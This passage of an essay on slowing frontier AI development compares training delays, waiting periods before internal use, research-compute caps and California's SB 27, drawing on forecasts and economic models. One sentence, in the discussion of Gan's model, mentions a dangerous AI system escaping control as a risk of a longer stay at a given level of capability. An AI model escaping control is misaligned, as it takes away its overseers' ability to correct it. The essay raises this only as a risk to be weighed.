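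Some of the people whose work it would slow also support it. Mowshowitz lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its backers, although one OpenAI employee had doubts about limiting research to a fixed share of compute. At the launch, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that companies know of basic safety practices but largely don't follow them because they are "not willing to risk falling behind" (White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A rule that applied to all of them would ease that fear, which is why companies might want a law requiring what they could already do voluntarily.

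### Delaying one training run

The longest stage of building a model is usually pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. The simplest way for a developer to slow down is to start this stage later, as Anthropic did.

Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

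The main reason is probably that research continues during the delay. If engineers find a better training method in those six weeks, they can use it when the run begins, so the late model is better than the one the company would have built on time. For example, if a run that starts 42 days late produces a model that is 39 days more advanced, the company has lost only three days.

The delay also affects only one company. If two developers would both reach some dangerous ability next December and only one loses six weeks, the other still reaches it in December.

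A late start does almost nothing to slow AI development, but it can still be useful. Anthropic can spend the six weeks improving its security and safety methods before it has a more capable model to protect.

### A waiting period before a model may do research

A waiting period restricts how a developer uses a finished model. Amodei compares it to the control rod of a nuclear reactor, because it limits how quickly one generation of AI can speed up work on the next. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a rule could operate:

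1. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. It sends an auditor a hash of each one, a short code that identifies its exact weights.
2. For a set number of days, the developer may test that checkpoint for safety but may not put it to other work inside the company. It may continue to train it.
3. When the period ends, staff may use the checkpoint for research and programming.
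4. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named checkpoint early, for instance to stop another model that is already doing damage.

The waiting period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults appear only after long use or when many agents work together. It would apply only to a model substantially more capable than the last one that completed it.

annawang considered a stricter version that would also stop the developer from training the next checkpoint. The objection was that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also pile up better methods during the wait and apply them all at once when it ended.

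How much time a waiting period costs depends on how much better the new model is at research. If it makes research *k* times as fast as the old model does, a wait of *w* days costs

*w* × (1 − 1/*k*) days

because the researchers continue with the old model. When the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait costs 30 days. When it adds only 20%, the wait costs 10 days. But the loss recurs with each generation, so five generations that each double the speed would lose 150 days in total, far more than the length of one wait.

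Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress with and without a waiting period. A 14-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. As with the formula, they attribute the limited delay to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

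The delay also grows more slowly than the wait. A 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day wait, but the delay it causes is only 3.4 times as long. This is likely because a longer wait slows progress, so the model researchers are allowed to use is not as far behind the one they can't use yet.

Lifland used the project's modelling to estimate how much a wait would delay two earlier milestones. A 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

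These are medians from very wide ranges, and the assumptions favour the rule. Lifland assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has promised a narrower 14-day wait, which it calls an experiment and applies only to models that advance the frontier.

### A cap on research compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on how much of its compute a developer may use to make AI more capable. The cap depends on knowing how a company uses its chips, so their plan begins with record-keeping.

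The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a developer spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Capping that research at 15% would force it to move most of its research compute to other uses. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would add a year before an intelligence explosion, the rapid advance that could follow once AI takes over AI research. They say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

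Another model gives a similar figure. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), research speed is proportional to the square root of the compute it receives, so halving the compute cuts the speed by about 29%. The model covers 18 months in which research normally gets 50% of a developer's compute. Under a 15% cap, research would start at about 55% of its usual speed. Because the developer's total compute keeps growing, Gan's equations imply that the period would last about 25 months, a delay of seven months. Gan based the 18-month scenario on the AI Futures Project's work, so the model is only a partly independent check.

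A cap could speed up adoption while it slows development. In the example where research falls to about a fifth of compute, the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. People would wait longer for better models but could use the existing ones more. The developer would probably also earn more for a while, which makes a cap easier for investors to accept than a full pause.

### Why the forecasts can't be ranked by ratio

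| Measure | Applies to | End point | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in training | One run at one company | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day waiting period | Each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on research compute | All research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

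Each day of the training delay delays AI development by about an hour and a half, while each day of the 60-day wait delays it by about two days. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the training delay happens once and the waiting period applies to every model. The gap therefore doesn't show that waiting periods are more than 30 times as effective. Nobody has forecast the effect of a repeated training delay, such as six weeks for every run at every leading company over one year.

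The end points also differ. A repeated rule has more time to accumulate delay before superintelligence than before the automation of AI research, so the same 14-day wait adds two weeks in one row and 37 days in another. A cap has no ratio because it is a share of compute, not a length of time.

All five forecasts also come from the AI Futures Project or use its model. If that model exaggerates how much AI will speed up research, the waiting periods in every row will be wrong. The project has said that it wants a slowdown. That preference gives it no obvious reason to report that Anthropic's delay achieves only two to three days, but it might make the group too hopeful about the cap it designed.

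### What SB 27 would do, and the numbers it leaves blank

SB 27 combines a cap with a waiting period, both starting on 1 April 2027. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. During the waiting period, a developer could train, test and sell a new model and use it for safety and security, but not to automate its own frontier research.

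From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety. Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute, as Newsweek describes.

The bill doesn't yet say what share of compute the cap would allow, how long the waiting period would last, or what percentage of its revenue a company could be fined, so its effect on development can't be forecast. A cap of 60% would hardly affect the developer in Larsen and Dean's example, while a cap of 15% might delay it by many months. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, say that it might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so.

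Lifland and colleagues worry most about an exemption for smaller models. The cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer that had to wait several months to use its newest large model could use the latest methods to train a model just below the threshold, then use it for research immediately. They think methods already improve fast enough for such a model to beat the older large models that the law would allow. They recommend removing or rewriting the exemption.

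Developers could avoid the rules in other ways:

- Only spending on models above the threshold counts towards the $1 billion, so a company might shift enough work to smaller models to escape the cap entirely.
- A start-up outside the law could use a frontier developer's newest model for research at once, and the results might find their way back to the developer.
- Each developer chooses how to measure its operations. One with many kinds of chips could assign jobs to them in whatever way makes its research share look smallest.

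Independent verification of the monthly reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit companies before then. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, through court orders and fines. Each violation could be fined, for each day, up to $1 million or an unspecified share of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. These fines could become enormous, but they would do little to deter violations that the state can't detect.

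The law might also come too late. One member of the AI Futures Project thinks there is an about even chance that AI will be able to automate AI research by May 2027, a month after the cap would begin. The other authors expect this later in 2027. Congress could also override the law before it had much effect, and the draft by Obernolte and Trahan would override it.

### Critics who want more, and one who wants none

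In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that the 14-day wait is so short that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would take AI beyond human control and that no progress happens during the waits. Even then, the promised waits would delay that point by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of that because they assume research continues during the waits. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its rivals do.

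According to the forecast for the late training run, one company's delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The case for a company stopping on its own therefore depends mostly on whether it would persuade other companies and governments to follow. Häggström would answer that a company on course to destroy the world has to stop whether or not others follow.

Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far too short for that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that in many scenarios only aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months would avoid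 a catastrophe, and he recommends lobbying California to get one. The legislators' package of 7 December included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Fewer people who take these risks seriously hold the opposite view, but wolajacy (2026) defends it in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. Wolajacy argues that recent progress depends on a huge flow of investment, which grows because investors expect progress to continue. A pause would break that cycle, and restarting it would be hard, so a short pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. Wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

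It is reasonable to worry that a full pause might well drive away investors who expected rapid growth. The worry is weaker for a cap that moves chips from research to paying customers, and weaker still for a 60-day wait. Nobody has measured how investors would respond to any of these policies.

Those who fear losing to China have a stronger objection. A rule that delayed American developers by 126 days would use up a four-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Lifland and colleagues reply in their August proposals that the rule would also slow Chinese companies, though by less, because they would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal.

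This disagreement also affects how much slowing is likely. Macroscopic Ventures asked a panel of forecasters from the Swift Centre how long deliberate pacing would delay AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. According to Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, they gave a 19% chance to a delay of a year or more. The median delay was about four months and the average about eight. Some thought voluntary measures had already added a month of delay.

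The forecasters disagreed most about long delays. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17% to 80%, mainly because they had different expectations about China. They also thought states were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing but less able to cause a major delay.

### The best speed for society

A person can want AI to arrive later without disliking technology. In economists' models of how fast a society should develop something that brings both wealth and danger, the best speed is often below the maximum.

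Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied an extreme version in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where AI raises living standards but might kill everyone. In his model, it is worth continuing as long as

*g* > *δ* × *v*

Here *g* is the yearly growth in consumption that AI provides, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In one of his examples, *g* is 10%, *δ* is 1% and *v* starts at 6. As people become richer, they value another purchase less and staying alive more, so *v* rises. Society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

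How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Under a common assumption, in which doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of happiness, *v* takes 40 years to reach 10. By then the total chance of extinction is about 33%. If the benefit falls faster, society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%. So two people can agree on every fact about AI and still want very different policies. Jones also finds that society should accept more risk if AI lengthens lives, because the benefit and the risk are then both in years of life.

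Jones treats AI as something to continue or stop. Acemoglu and Lensman model its adoption over time, with society learning about the danger along the way. Their model explains why companies may move too fast. In their model, the best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster if no disaster occurs. When the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, a more powerful technology should spread more slowly. Their result concerns adoption, so it would support limits on where people use AI more directly than limits on research.

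The value of waiting depends on how researchers learn. They can learn by waiting, for instance by studying today's models more thoroughly, or by doing, which means building more advanced models, since some faults appear only in those. Gan notes that Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) derive a speed limit that adapts when a company learns in both ways. SB 27's power to change its limits over time is closer to this adaptive limit than a fixed 14-day wait is. If most learning came from doing, a strict limit would postpone the danger while researchers learned little about it.

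Slowing AI development can add risk. Gan separates the danger of each step forward from the danger of remaining at a given level of ability. In his model, a slower pace doesn't reduce the first danger, and it prolongs the second by giving a dangerous AI system more time to escape control or reach people who would misuse it. Slowing helps only when safety knowledge accumulates fast enough to outweigh this longer exposure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) reach a related conclusion, that faster development can reduce total risk if standing still is also dangerous.

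In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point about people who are already alive, comparing humanity to a patient with serious heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the risk of death accumulates every day. It can make sense to wait for a better surgeon, but not forever. In his models, the best choice is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before putting it to full use. That would support a waiting period near the end more than a cap that starts years earlier.

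Gan also considers whether a government could avoid slowing research by making developers divert compute from their customers to safety research, which would leave the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In his main scenario, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The best rule he tested that also slowed research reduced the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

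This is a serious challenge to pacing, since almost all of the available safety comes without delaying the technology. But 51% is still a terrible risk. To reduce it further, a government would have to take more compute from customers, and each cut hurts them more than the last. Slowing research then becomes the less harmful way to free up compute.

The answer also changes in Gan's model once research uses more than 64% of a developer's compute, because taking compute from research then becomes the cheaper choice. According to one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If most of that went to making models more capable, the cheapest way for that company to fund more safety would be to slow its research.
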